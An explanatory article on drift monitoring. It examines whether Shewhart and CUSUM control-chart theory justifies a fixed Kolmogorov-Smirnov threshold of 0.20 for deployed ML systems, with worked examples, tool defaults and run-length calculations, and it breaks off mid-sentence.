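# Does Shewhart and CUSUM theory justify a fixed 0.20 KS drift threshold for deployed AI systems?

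## What the 0.20 rule measures and where the number comes from

Drift monitoring means checking whether the data passing through a deployed machine-learning system still resemble the data from a period when the system worked as intended. The data can be inputs, such as the incomes of loan applicants, or outputs, such as the risk scores a model gives them. Drift is a change over time in the distribution of either. Teams watch for it largely because they often cannot measure performance directly. Arthur's *Monitoring Production ML Model Inputs Practically and Efficiently* gives the example of a credit model that predicts whether people will repay within a year. The model's owner must wait until the year is over to learn whether the predictions were right, but can see a shift in the applicants immediately.

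The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance is a widely used measure of drift. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Some monitoring rules call for retraining a system, or re-auditing its safety, fairness or performance, once the KS distance between its current data and a reference sample exceeds 0.20.

A limit of this kind resembles the limit on a control chart, a graph that factories have used since the 1920s to decide when a production process has changed. Control charts have a well-developed theory of where to set the limit. Whether that theory supports 0.20 depends first on what a KS distance of 0.20 means and where the figure came from.

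### Computing the distance

For example, a team might deploy an assistant that answers customers' questions and use an automatic grader to score each response from 0 to 100. At launch, the team sets aside a reference sample of m scores from a period it has examined and found acceptable. From then on, it collects new scores in batches of n, called windows, and compares each window with the reference sample.

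The comparison uses the empirical distribution function, which gives for any score x the share of a sample that lies at or below x. Drawn as a graph it is a staircase that starts at 0, climbs by 1/n at each of the n scores and ends at 1. The KS distance D is the largest vertical gap between two such staircases:

D = max over x of | F_window(x) − F_reference(x) |

Suppose the reference sample holds the scores 52, 61, 70, 78 and 90, and the window holds 41, 55, 58, 66 and 81. The gap can change only at a score in one of the samples, so checking these ten scores is enough.

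| Score x | Sample it belongs to | F_reference(x) | F_window(x) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | window | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 52 | reference | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 55 | window | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 58 | window | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 61 | reference | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 66 | window | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 70 | reference | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 78 | reference | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 81 | window | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
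| 90 | reference | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The largest gap, D, is 0.4. It first appears at 58, where three of the five window scores are 58 or lower, compared with only one of the five reference scores.

D depends only on the order of the scores, so taking the logarithm of every score, or moving from a 100-point scale to a 10-point one, does not change it. D also has no sign, so an assistant that has improved and one that has worsened by the same amount can have the same D. *Presenting Univariate Drift Detection Methods*, from NannyML, which makes an open-source monitoring library, attributes the measure's popularity to its fixed 0-to-1 range and ease of interpretation. According to DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, the KS test is more sensitive to changes in the centre of a distribution than to changes in the tails.

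### False alarms and run lengths

The 0.20 rule raises an alarm whenever D between a window and the reference sample exceeds 0.20. The five-score window above would trigger it, but that is not much evidence of drift. If all ten scores came independently from one unchanged distribution, the five reference scores and five window scores could fall in 252 equally likely orders. D is 0.20 in only 32 of them, those in which sorting the scores and splitting them into consecutive pairs puts one score from each sample in every pair. D is larger in the other 220, so the rule would raise an alarm in 87% of such comparisons even with no drift.

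Real monitoring uses more than five scores, but the same thing happens on a smaller scale with any sample. Deepchecks' *Feature Drift*, a tutorial for an open-source Python library that tests data and models, compares two samples of 1,000 random numbers from the same normal distribution and gets a KS distance of 0.055, although the true distance is zero. A measured D therefore includes sampling noise as well as any real change, and the amount of noise depends on the sample sizes n and m.

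In control-chart theory, a process is in control while it still follows the distribution it had when the team set up the chart, and an alarm during that time is a false alarm. The run length is the number of windows until the first alarm. The average run length while the process is in control (ARL0) is the mean time to a false alarm and should be long. The average run length after a given change (ARL1) is the mean detection delay and should be short.

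If each in-control window has a 1-in-200 chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the ARL0 is 200 windows, or roughly six and a half months at one window a day. If a particular drop in quality raises the chance of an alarm to 1 in 4 per window, the ARL1 for that drop is 4 windows. Both figures are averages, and individual run lengths vary widely. With an ARL0 of 200, the chance of at least one false alarm in the first 50 windows is about 22%.

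ARL0 depends on the rule, the sample size and the in-control process, while ARL1 also depends on the change to be detected. Raising the threshold lengthens both. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) measures the same two quantities under plainer names when comparing five drift detectors. It counts the days out of 30 with an alarm when nothing has changed, and the days from the onset of drift to the first detection.

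### How large a change 0.20 is

With sampling noise set aside, a true KS distance of 0.20 has a simple meaning for normally distributed scores. Let the reference have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the mean move by δ standard deviations while the spread stays the same. The gap between the two distribution functions at x is Φ(x) − Φ(x − δ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. It is widest where the two bell curves cross, halfway between the means at x = δ/2. There it equals

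D = Φ(δ/2) − Φ(−δ/2) = 2Φ(δ/2) − 1

Setting this to 0.20 gives Φ(δ/2) = 0.60, so δ/2 ≈ 0.253 and δ ≈ 0.51. A KS distance of 0.20 therefore corresponds to a shift of about half a standard deviation. If the assistant's scores had a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10 at launch, the mean has dropped to about 65 or risen to about 75. After the drop, 60% of responses score below 67.5, compared with 40% at launch.

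For small shifts, the formula is nearly linear, with D ≈ 0.4δ. NannyML's *Choosing Univariate Drift Detection Methods* shows the KS statistic rising roughly linearly in simulations with normal data as the mean shifts by up to one unit. A limit of 0.10 therefore corresponds to a mean shift of about a quarter of a standard deviation, and each additional 0.04 adds about a tenth of a standard deviation.

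D is much less sensitive to changes in spread. If the mean stays the same and the standard deviation doubles, D rises to only 0.16. It reaches 0.20 only when the standard deviation grows to about 2.4 times its original value. An assistant could therefore start giving many more very good and very bad answers and still stay under the limit.

The third case does not assume a normal distribution. Suppose a share q of the responses changes and the rest keep their old distribution. Then the true KS distance cannot exceed q, however extreme the change. If 15% of the responses start scoring zero, for example, the distance is at most 0.15. When fewer than a fifth of the responses change, the measured distance can therefore exceed 0.20 only because of sampling noise. Whether a fifth is the right share depends on how serious the failures are.

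### Where the figure comes from

The closest match in working software is Deepchecks' *PropertyDrift*, a check for text data that turns each text into measurable properties, such as its length, and compares their distributions in two datasets. For numeric properties, it uses the KS statistic by default. Users can add a pass-or-fail condition, *PropertyDrift.add_condition_drift_score_less_than*, which has a default limit of 0.2. The limit is the same whether the samples hold 100 texts, the default minimum, or 100,000.

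A KS limit of 0.20 does exist as a default, and exceeding it triggers a failed check. Deepchecks' *Drift User Guide* advises users who suspect drift to look for its cause by hand first, then retrain the model, adjust its outputs, or do nothing, since not all drift is bad. None of the monitoring tools discussed here ties a KS distance of 0.20 to compulsory retraining or a re-audit. A law, a technical standard or a company's internal policy may still do so, but the tools' documentation cites none.

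In its notes on the 0.2 default, Deepchecks acknowledges that KS has no common industry standard. It gives 0.2 as the industry standard for a different measure, the Population Stability Index (PSI).

PSI comes from credit scoring, where lenders use it to check whether this year's applicants resemble those on whom they built a scorecard. The analyst sorts the reference data into bins, often ten of equal size, and finds the share of the reference (p) and of the new data (q) in each bin. Then

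PSI = Σ (q − p) · ln(q / p)

with the sum running over the bins. By convention, lenders treat a value below 0.10 as stable, a value between 0.10 and 0.20 or 0.25 as a moderate change worth investigating, and anything higher as a major change. The upper edge is not settled, and neither is the habit of using it as the alarm level. Singh calls 0.2 the standard industry setting. Evidently AI's *Data drift parameters*, which covers versions up to 0.6.7 of that company's monitoring library, has 0.1 as the default PSI limit. Arthur uses 0.3 as its example and then asks where such a number came from.

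The KS limit of 0.2 may be the PSI limit reused, and the history of Deepchecks' defaults is consistent with that. In an early version of its drift condition for tabular data, *TrainTestFeatureDrift.add_condition_drift_score_not_greater_than*, the 0.2 limit applied only to PSI. Numeric features had a limit of 0.1 on the Earth Mover's Distance, which measures how much work it takes to reshape one distribution into the other. In another version, *TrainTestFeatureDrift.add_condition_drift_score_less_than*, 0.2 had become the limit for categorical scores in general, while the limit for numeric scores was still 0.1. In the text check described above, numeric scores default to KS, and the categorical and numeric limits are both 0.2.

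That sequence suggests, but does not prove, that the number spread from PSI to related measures. Deepchecks does not explain the change, and a developer looking for a round number could have settled on 0.2 without thinking of PSI. The documentation does show that developers use a good deal of discretion in setting these limits. The tutorial with the two samples of 1,000 uses a KS limit of 0.1. For a model's predictions, Deepchecks' *PredictionDrift.add_condition_drift_score_less_than* has a limit of 0.15, which the developers reached by cutting the usual default by 25% because they consider drift in predictions more important. That is a sensible reason for a tighter limit, but it has nothing to do with an error rate.

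Carrying the 0.20 threshold over from PSI to KS would make little difference for a simple shift in the mean of a normal distribution. The half-standard-deviation shift that gives D = 0.20 gives a PSI of about 0.24 with ten equal-sized bins, close to the upper edge of the conventional bands. The two measures can disagree on other kinds of drift. When the standard deviation doubles and the mean stays the same, the ten-bin PSI is about 0.49, roughly twice the level that lenders regard as major, while the KS distance is the 0.16 found earlier. A team using PSI would investigate this change, but the 0.20 KS rule would not flag it unless sampling noise pushed the distance over the threshold.

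Arthur objects to any universal constant, arguing that the right limit depends on the shape of the training data. This objection is weaker for the KS distance, D. When two independent samples come from the same continuous distribution, the random variation in D depends on the two sample sizes but not on the shape of the distribution. However, a fixed 0.20 does not adjust for sample size.

Another 0.2 used in drift detection is measured in standard deviations. DataEval caps the sample size for one of its tests at 75 so that the test reacts only to mean shifts of about 0.2 standard deviations or more. For normal scores with constant spread, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations corresponds to a KS distance of about 0.08.

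### The other KS in credit scoring

In the credit literature, "KS" usually refers to how well a scorecard separates borrowers who repay from borrowers who default, rather than to drift. It is the largest gap between the two groups' score distribution functions, using scores from the same period. Openlayer, a company that sells AI evaluation software, describes it as a measure of discriminatory power.

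Both uses calculate KS the same way, but a lender wants a large gap between good and bad borrowers and a small gap between this year's scores and last year's. A separation KS of 0.20 indicates a weak scorecard, because even at the best cut-off, the share of bad borrowers scoring below it is only 20 percentage points higher than the share of good borrowers. Lenders' rules of thumb for acceptable separation KS values don't apply to drift. A scorecard can still separate good borrowers from bad after the applicant population has changed a lot, and it can lose that ability even when the overall distribution of scores has hardly changed.

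Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses KS in a third way. Its *Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS)* defines a bias metric that compares outcomes between two groups of people. In its example, a college rejects 40% of one group of applicants, waitlists 40% and accepts 20%. For the other group, the figures are 20%, 10% and 70%. The metric is the largest difference between the groups in any single outcome, here 0.5 for acceptances. It doesn't measure change over time, so a limit on it is no precedent for a drift threshold.

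### What other tools use instead

Amazon's monitoring service applies a fixed limit to the KS distance, the maximum gap between two distribution functions. The default limit in AWS's *Schema for Constraints (constraints.json file)* is 0.1, half that of the 0.20 rule. The service also offers a "robust" variant, based on the two-sample KS test, for when there are too few samples.

It is more common to set the threshold on a p-value than on the distance itself. The p-value is the probability that two samples of the given sizes would show a distance at least this large if both came from the same distribution. Evidently AI uses the KS test by default for numeric columns with up to 1,000 objects and reports drift when the p-value is below 0.05. Seldon's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov*, which documents the Alibi Detect library, also uses 0.05 in its example, and the library returns the distance only as an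 option. ModelOp's *Data & Concept Drift Monitoring* suggests 0.05 for the KS test too. For the Jensen-Shannon distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, ModelOp warns that no cut-off is universally accepted.

| Tool | Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Deepchecks (text properties) | KS distance | 0.2 by default |
| AWS | KS distance | 0.1 by default |
| Evidently AI (up to 1,000 objects) | p-value of the KS test | 0.05 by default |
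| Seldon | p-value of the KS test | 0.05 in its example |
| ModelOp | p-value of the KS test | 0.05 as a suggestion |

Going back from p-values to distances makes sense because, with enough data, a p-value falls below 0.05 for differences too small to matter. Evidently AI warns that the KS test can be "too sensitive" on larger datasets, and its older documentation describes switching to a distance measure for numeric data with more than 1,000 objects. A fixed distance threshold such as 0.20 avoids alarms about trivial differences in large samples because it is based on the size of the change, but it comes with no stated rate of false alarms.

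Other suppliers let customers set the threshold. According to *Set up data drift monitoring*, DataRobot supports only PSI as its drift metric and lets deployment owners change the thresholds. Microsoft describes an Azure monitoring service that compares a test statistic or distance with a limit the user specifies.

In research on when to retrain, the policy closest to the rule does not use a fixed 0.20 either. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, studied a credit-risk model on 1.35 million loans, evaluated year by year from 2010 to 2018. They averaged the KS distance over the numeric features, combined it with a similar average for the categorical ones, and set two cut-offs for the combined score. The policy does nothing below the lower cut-off, recalibrates the model's probabilities between the two only if their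 calibration has also deteriorated, and retrains the model above the upper one. They used midpoints between observed drift values as candidate cut-offs and chose among them by comparing the cost of intervening with the stability of the model's performance.

The default in NannyML's *Thresholds* is the closest to a control chart. The library splits the reference data into chunks, calculates the drift measure for each chunk, and sets the limits at the mean of those values plus or minus three standard deviations. The upper limit may be well below 0.20 if the KS distance varies little from chunk to chunk, or above 0.20 if small chunks make it vary widely. Walter Shewhart chose the same multiple of three for his charts at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s.

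## How Shewhart and CUSUM charts set a threshold

Shewhart set the limit at three standard deviations, so its value depends on how much the plotted quantity varies when nothing is wrong. Shewhart (1931), in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, developed the method for mass-produced telephone parts, which vary from batch to batch. Some of that variation comes from many small influences that nobody can usefully trace, which Shewhart called chance causes. Some has an assignable cause, which an engineer can find and remove, such as a bad lot of raw material. The control chart is a procedure for deciding when to look for an assignable cause.

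### Setting the limits

Later writers divide the work into two phases. In Phase I, the engineer gathers data from ordinary production, groups pieces made under similar conditions into small samples, and calculates a statistic for each sample, such as the average or the share of defective pieces. The centre line is the mean of that statistic, and the control limits are three standard deviations above and below it. In Phase II, the engineer plots the same statistic for each new sample and looks for a cause whenever a point falls outside the limits. This test uses only one point at a time, so ten samples in a row just inside the upper limit raise no alarm unless the engineer adds rules for such patterns.

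In one of Shewhart's examples, inspectors checked about 483 pieces of one type of telephone apparatus each month for a year, and the share of defective pieces averaged 1.09%. For samples of size n with an average defective share p̄, the standard deviation of the share is √(p̄(1 − p̄)/n), or 0.47 percentage points here. The upper control limit is three standard deviations above the average, at 1.09 + 3 × 0.47, or 2.5%. The lower limit would be negative, so Shewhart set it to zero. The defective share exceeded the upper limit in two months, May (3.01%) and October (2.80%), and engineers later found at least some of the causes.

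Type B's worst month was February, at 3.03%, slightly above any month for type A. But inspectors checked only about 149 pieces of type B a month, and smaller samples vary more. The same formula gives type B an upper limit of 3.3%, so there was no reason to search for a cause in February. A fixed 3% limit for both products would have flagged that month and missed type A's October, which did show a sign of trouble beyond chance.

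The limits also depend on which variation the engineer includes in the standard deviation. Shewhart had 204 readings of the electrical resistance of a new insulating material, and split them into groups of four in the order they were taken. The variation within the groups implied a standard deviation of about 328 megohms. The standard deviation of all 204 readings together was 465, because it also included the shifts between groups that the chart was meant to reveal. Limits based on the larger figure would have been about 40% wider. Several group averages fell outside the narrower limits. Researchers then found and removed several causes of the variation, and a second series of readings stayed within the limits.

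The same problem can arise in drift monitoring. NannyML's three-sigma limits, for example, widen if the reference period already contains some drift.

### Why three standard deviations

If the plotted statistic has a normal distribution, it falls outside three standard deviations with probability p = 0.0027, half of that on each side. The mean time to a false alarm follows in one line. The first sample counts as one. With probability 1 − p it gives no alarm, and if the samples are independent, the expected wait then starts afresh:

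ARL0 = 1 + (1 − p) · ARL0, so ARL0 = 1/p

For p = 0.0027, ARL0 is about 370 samples. *Average Run Length (ARL)*, by the statistical software company SigmaXL, gives the same figure for a chart of single observations and notes that it is the mean of a geometric distribution. That distribution has a long right tail, so its median is well below its mean, and the chance of at least one false alarm reaches 50% by sample 257.

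The ARL0 of 370 assumes a normal distribution. Shewhart instead used Chebyshev's inequality, under which at least 1 − 1/t² of the values from any distribution with finite variance lie within t standard deviations of the mean. For t = 3 that is 89%, which guarantees an ARL0 of only 9 samples.

The true ARL0 is usually much higher than the guaranteed minimum, but it can still be far from 370. In-control KS distances, for example, have a longer right tail than a normal distribution. If the windows are large, the data are independent, and the reference sample is big enough for its own noise to be negligible, a limit at the mean plus three standard deviations gives a false alarm in about 0.87% of windows. That is an ARL0 of about 115 windows, so false alarms occur about three times as often as the usual 370 suggests.

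Shewhart himself defended the number on economic grounds. If the limits contain a share P of in-control samples, an engineer will search for nonexistent trouble an average of (1 − P)N times in N samples. Wider limits reduce the cost of these searches but increase the cost of missing real trouble. Some value of P minimizes the total cost, but Shewhart gave no formula for it. He wrote only that experience indicates t = 3 "seems to be an acceptable economic value."

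Shewhart argued that only evidence that a criterion works can justify its use, and that a "fine ancestry of highbrow statistical theorems" cannot. His main evidence was a study of about thirty mass-produced telephone items. In 1923–24, 68% of the results were in control and 1.4% of the pieces were defective. By 1926, after engineers had found the causes of points outside the limits, 84% were in control and 0.8% of the pieces were defective. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. The insulation study offers a different kind of support, because the researchers kept looking for causes after all the points were inside the limits and found none.

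Shewhart's control charts offer some precedent for a universal KS threshold because they also use a conventional number. Shewhart conceded that the best P may differ from one product to another, but still thought it necessary to adopt one value that would be acceptable for practically all of them. However, his convention sets the limit at a multiple of the in-control variation, so the limit changes with the sample size and the process, as the two kinds of apparatus show. The 0.20 rule instead fixes the limit itself.

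### Control limits and specification limits

Factories used another kind of fixed limit long before the control chart appeared in 1924. In Shewhart's example, a shaft has to fit and turn in a bearing, so the shaft must measure between 0.7496 and 0.7500 inches and the bearing between 0.7502 and 0.7507, which leaves a gap of at least 0.0002 inches. These are called tolerance limits, or specification limits. They depend on what the shaft has to do, so a lathe twice as precise would not change them.

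Shewhart (1939), in *Statistical Method from the Viewpoint of Quality Control*, explained that inspectors use the tolerance limits to accept or reject finished pieces, while engineers use the control limits, which generally lie inside the tolerance limits, to decide when to examine the process. The factory can still sell a shaft that is outside the control limits but inside the tolerance limits, but that shaft is a warning that later ones may fall outside the tolerance limits.

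The 0.20 rule has the form of a tolerance limit. It does not change with sampling variation, and it makes sense only if a KS distance of 0.20 is about as much change as the system can tolerate. A control chart cannot show whether that is true, because it depends on the consequences of the change. Even if a team had grounds for the claim, Shewhart's arrangement would require a second, tighter limit, calculated from the in-control variation, to prompt an investigation before the distance reached 0.20. With small windows, the control limit may come out above 0.20, in which case the windows are too noisy to show whether the system is within its tolerance.

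Shewhart also warned against treating a control limit as a significance test. A test's error probability follows exactly from its assumptions, whereas a control limit has to be justified by how well it works in practice. He still required the chance of searching for a cause when there is none to stay below a prescribed value, a requirement that the 0.20 rule leaves out.

### Page's cumulative sum

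A Shewhart chart on single observations is slow to detect small changes. If the mean moves by one standard deviation, the nearer limit is still two standard deviations away, and an observation crosses it only about 2.3% of the time. The British statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart, which adds up small departures until they amount to something. To detect an increase in the mean, the chart tracks

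S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ0 − k), starting from S_0 = 0

and raises an alarm when S_t exceeds h. Here x_t is the new observation and μ0 is the in-control mean. The constant k, often called the allowance, is subtracted every time, so that ordinary variation pulls the sum back towards zero. The usual choice for k is half the shift that the engineer wants to detect quickly. The constant h is the alarm threshold. Both are normally expressed in standard deviations of x.

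A second sum with the signs reversed detects decreases, and a chart that runs both sums is two-sided. For the customer-service assistant in the earlier example, whose scores have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, a decrease is the change to worry about. The table below covers ten responses, with k = 0.5 and h = 5. The shortfall is how far the score falls below 70, in standard deviations.

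| Response | Score | Shortfall | Shortfall − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 63 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 71 | −0.1 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 66 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 58 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 52 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 61 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 49 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 59 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 54 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 5.7 |

The sum passes 5 at the tenth response. A Shewhart chart of the same scores would have its lower limit at 40 and would not have signaled, since the lowest score was 49. The CUSUM also gives an estimate of when the problem began. The sum was last at zero after response 4, so the most likely starting point is response 5. The scores average 55.5 from that response on.

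Choosing h is a matter of choosing a false-alarm rate. For independent normal data, an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives the average run length of a one-sided CUSUM when the true mean has moved by δ standard deviations:

ARL ≈ (exp(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²), where Δ = δ − k and b = h + 1.166

When Δ is zero, the formula reduces to b². With k = 0.5, h = 5 and no shift, the formula gives an average of about 940 observations before a false alarm. A two-sided chart can give a false alarm in either direction, which halves the figure to about 470. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the standard value, 465. For a shift of one standard deviation, the approximation gives an average detection delay of about 10 observations.

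Raising h from 5 to 6 lengthens the two-sided ARL0 to about 1,290 observations but increases the delay in detecting a one-sigma shift only to about 12. SAS's documentation describes choosing h and k from two desired run lengths, one on target and one after a given shift. It lists design by error probabilities and design by costs as alternatives. As with a Shewhart chart, many false alarms occur well before the mean run length. In a simulation by SigmaXL, a CUSUM had an in-control median run length of 255 observations, well below its mean.

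### The likelihood-ratio form

Subtracting half the shift looks arbitrary, but it has a reason. Let f0 be the distribution of the data before a change and f1 the distribution after it. The log-likelihood ratio of an observation,

ℓ(x) = ln( f1(x) / f0(x) )

is positive when x is more probable under f1 and negative when it is more probable under f0. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, write both charts in terms of it. The Shewhart chart raises an alarm when ℓ of the latest observation, or the latest batch, exceeds a threshold. The CUSUM adds the values up:

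W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + ℓ(x_t))

Before a change, ℓ is negative on average, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. Once the change occurs, ℓ becomes positive on average and the sum climbs.

For a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 whose mean moves from 0 to δ, ℓ(x) equals δ(x − δ/2). W is therefore δ times Page's sum with k = δ/2, and h sets the likelihood ratio at which the chart raises an alarm. For δ = 1 and h = 5, it does so once the observations since the estimated start of the shift are e⁵, or about 150, times as probable under the shift as under no change.

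The same method works for data that are far from normally distributed. Suppose 5% of the assistant's responses usually fail some check, and the team wants to know quickly if that rises to 10%. Each failure adds ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.69 to the sum and each pass subtracts 0.054, so it takes about 13 passes to cancel one failure.

Xie and colleagues illustrate the trade-off in choosing h with simulated data whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, a change far too small to see on a plot. With a threshold of 2 on W, the CUSUM detected the change 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have been faster, but it had already given a false alarm at observation 112. The delay of 60 was also rather lucky, since Siegmund's approximation gives an average of about 250 for a threshold of 2 when W starts from zero.

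### How the two charts compare

The table gives average run lengths, in single observations, for independent normal data with a known mean and standard deviation.

| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Shewhart chart, limits at ±3 | Two-sided CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ARL0) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
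| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The CUSUM chart gives fewer false alarms than the Shewhart chart and still detects shifts of half or one standard deviation about four times as fast. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for shifts of three or more standard deviations, because one extreme observation is enough to trigger it. The row for half a standard deviation matters most here, because a shift of that size in the mean of a normal distribution corresponds to a KS distance of 0.20.

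This comparison somewhat overstates the CUSUM's advantage, because drift monitors usually test windows of data, which also combine evidence across observations. A Shewhart chart on the averages of ten observations can have its limits tightened until the ARL0 is again about 465 observations. If the change starts at the beginning of a window, this chart detects a one-sigma shift after about 12 observations on average and a half-sigma shift after about 42, compared with 10 and 38 for the CUSUM. It is slower on a two-sigma shift, because it has to wait for the window to fill while the CUSUM needs only four observations. A windowed rule is therefore not necessarily slow, provided that the window length suits the change and the limit is set for that length.

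Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, tested both charts on medical images used as inputs to an AI system. They reduced each image to a single number, its distance from the average of the images the system was built for, and set the control limits from the mean and standard deviation of that distance in the training data. Three-sigma limits worked well for detecting individual images of the wrong kind, and the CUSUM was better at finding small, persistent drifts, as the run lengths would suggest.

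In one simulation, a hospital sent 100 chest X-rays a day, and the share of images that didn't belong rose from at most 1% to between 3% and 5%. The monitoring framework detected the increase within two days, with few false alarms. Because at most 5% of the images didn't belong, the true KS distance was at most 0.05, far below the 0.20 threshold.

The standard CUSUM chart also has a fixed threshold, h, so the 0.20 rule does not fail merely because its threshold is fixed. Once the engineer has chosen h, it stays the same from one observation to the next, as Shewhart's limits do, and only the sum changes. Some newer charts let the limit vary over time. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for checking whether a model's stated probabilities still match how often events happen. Varying limits are a refinement that the classical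 theory does not use.

Shewhart and CUSUM charts differ in how much past data they use, but both derive their limit from a chosen ARL0. The engineer decides how often a false alarm is tolerable, which is mostly a question of cost, and then solves for the limit given the sample size and in-control variation. This calculation could well give 0.20 for a team with the right window size, and 0.20 would then be a good control limit for that team, but the fixed rule is open to objection because it sets 0.20 without doing the calculation.

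### Optimality and the delay law

A strong theorem also supports the CUSUM. Detection procedures are hard to compare because one that does well for a change at observation 100 may do badly for a change at observation 1,000. In 1971 the mathematician Gary Lorden proposed judging each procedure by its worst case, which is the largest expected delay over all possible times of change and all possible sequences of data before the change. Among procedures whose ARL0 is at least some chosen value, the best has the smallest worst-case delay.

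Lorden proved that the CUSUM's detection delay approaches the shortest possible, in relative terms, as false alarms become rarer. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that, with a slight technical modification, the CUSUM is exactly optimal for any ARL0. Xie and colleagues point out that Lorden's criterion is pessimistic, because it assumes that the data just before the change were as unhelpful as possible. For a CUSUM, this means that the sum was at zero when the change came.

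For a given false-alarm rate, the Shewhart chart maximises the probability of detecting a change on the first sample after it happens. It is therefore the better choice for a team that can act only if it detects a change immediately. Teams that retrain or re-audit models are rarely in that position, because drift missed one week is still worth finding the next.

The theory also says how quickly any procedure can detect a change. To a first approximation, the smallest achievable delay is

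ARL1 ≈ ln(ARL0) / KL

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average value of ℓ(x) when the data come from f1. The reasoning is short. After the change, each observation adds KL to the CUSUM on average. The threshold that keeps false alarms down to one in ARL0 observations is roughly ln(ARL0). Dividing the height of the threshold by the rate of climb gives the delay.

For a shift of δ standard deviations in a normal mean, KL = δ²/2, so halving the shift quadruples the delay. The approximation is crude at ordinary settings. For δ = 1 and a one-sided ARL0 of 930, it gives 13.7 observations, but the true value is about 10. It is much better at showing how much a lower false-alarm rate lengthens the delay. Multiplying ARL0 by ten adds ln(10)/0.5, or about 4.6 observations, to the delay for a one-sigma shift. On a Shewhart chart of single observations, widening the limits to get the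 same tenfold improvement raises the average delay from 44 observations to about 240.

KL divergence and KS distance can rank the same changes very differently. The half-sigma shift that gives a KS distance of 0.20 has a KL divergence of about 0.13. Doubling the standard deviation gives a KS distance of only 0.16, which is under the threshold, but a KL divergence of 0.81. A CUSUM designed for that change would need only about a sixth as many observations as one designed for the half-sigma shift. The assistant whose failure rate goes from 5% to 10% is a less extreme case. The KS distance between the two pass-or-fail distributions is 0.05, a quarter of the 0.20 threshold, and the KL divergence is about 0.02. With an ARL0 of 10,000 responses, a CUSUM would need roughly 450 responses to detect the change.

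These results require independent observations and exact knowledge of the distributions before and after the change. Shewhart was sceptical that observations would be independent in practice. He compared measurements to numbered chips drawn from a bowl, with each chip put back and the bowl well mixed. In his experience, almost every set of measurements that people believed they had taken under constant conditions failed to behave like those draws. A monitoring team also has to estimate the in-control distribution from a limited reference sample, so it doesn't know that distribution exactly.

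The distribution after the change is the hardest to know. A CUSUM designed for one shift usually works for others, as the table shows, though not optimally, and it can be almost unable to detect a different type of change. For example, a chart on the mean may take a very long time to signal when two changes in the data cancel out on average. The KS distance has an advantage here because it requires no guess about the form of the drift. A team that doesn't know what kind of drift to expect might reasonably accept a slower method in exchange for a more general one, but it would still need a threshold with a known ARL0.

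### The Page-Hinkley test

Machine-learning engineers often use a CUSUM under another name, the Page-Hinkley test, which Franck and colleagues note has appeared on a list of the ten most popular methods for detecting drift. The test keeps a running total of x_t − μ0 − K and raises an alarm when the total rises more than H above its lowest point so far. For a fixed μ0, this is mathematically equivalent to Page's chart, because the total minus its lowest point so far equals a sum that restarts at zero whenever it would fall below zero.

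Drift detection papers often leave out the calibration used in quality control. Franck and colleagues explain that in quality control, μ0 is a target or an estimate from Phase I data, K is half the shift that matters, and H follows from the in-control ARL. Papers on drift detection most often set μ0 to the average of all observations so far, including the current one. If the mean shifts after 1,000 observations, then by observation 2,000 this running average has moved halfway to the new level, so the test measures departures from a baseline that already includes the drift. Some versions add a forgetting factor, which gives old observations less weight and is meant to make the test more responsive, but Franck and colleagues find it unclear how such a factor would work.

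They also found little or no discussion of process variation in the drift-detection literature, although it strongly affects how often false alarms occur. Suppose an engineer copies K = 0.5 and H = 5 from an example whose data had a standard deviation of 1. For that example, a one-sided test with a fixed μ0 has an ARL0 of about 930 observations. If the engineer's own data have a standard deviation of 2, the same values are k = 0.25 and h = 2.5 in standard deviations, and the ARL0 drops to about 27.

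## False alarms and detection delay under the 0.20 rule with independent data

The calculation used to detect a badly copied CUSUM constant also works for the 0.20 rule, which is a Shewhart chart that plots D and has only an upper limit. Two assumptions simplify the arithmetic, but they also make the rule look better than it is. The first is that each window holds n independent observations that no other window shares, since overlapping windows would give correlated values of D. The second is that the reference sample is so large that its sampling noise is negligible, so the team in effect knows the in-control distribution.

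### False alarms at each window size

While the system is in control, half of all responses should score below the in-control median. In a window of n responses, the share below it has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, so a gap of 0.20 at the median equals 0.4√n standard deviations. That is 2.8 standard deviations for a window of 50, 4 for 100 and 12.6 for 1,000.

D is the largest gap over all scores, so it passes 0.20 more often than the gap at the median does. The standard approximation for the chance that D exceeds a limit d in a single in-control window is

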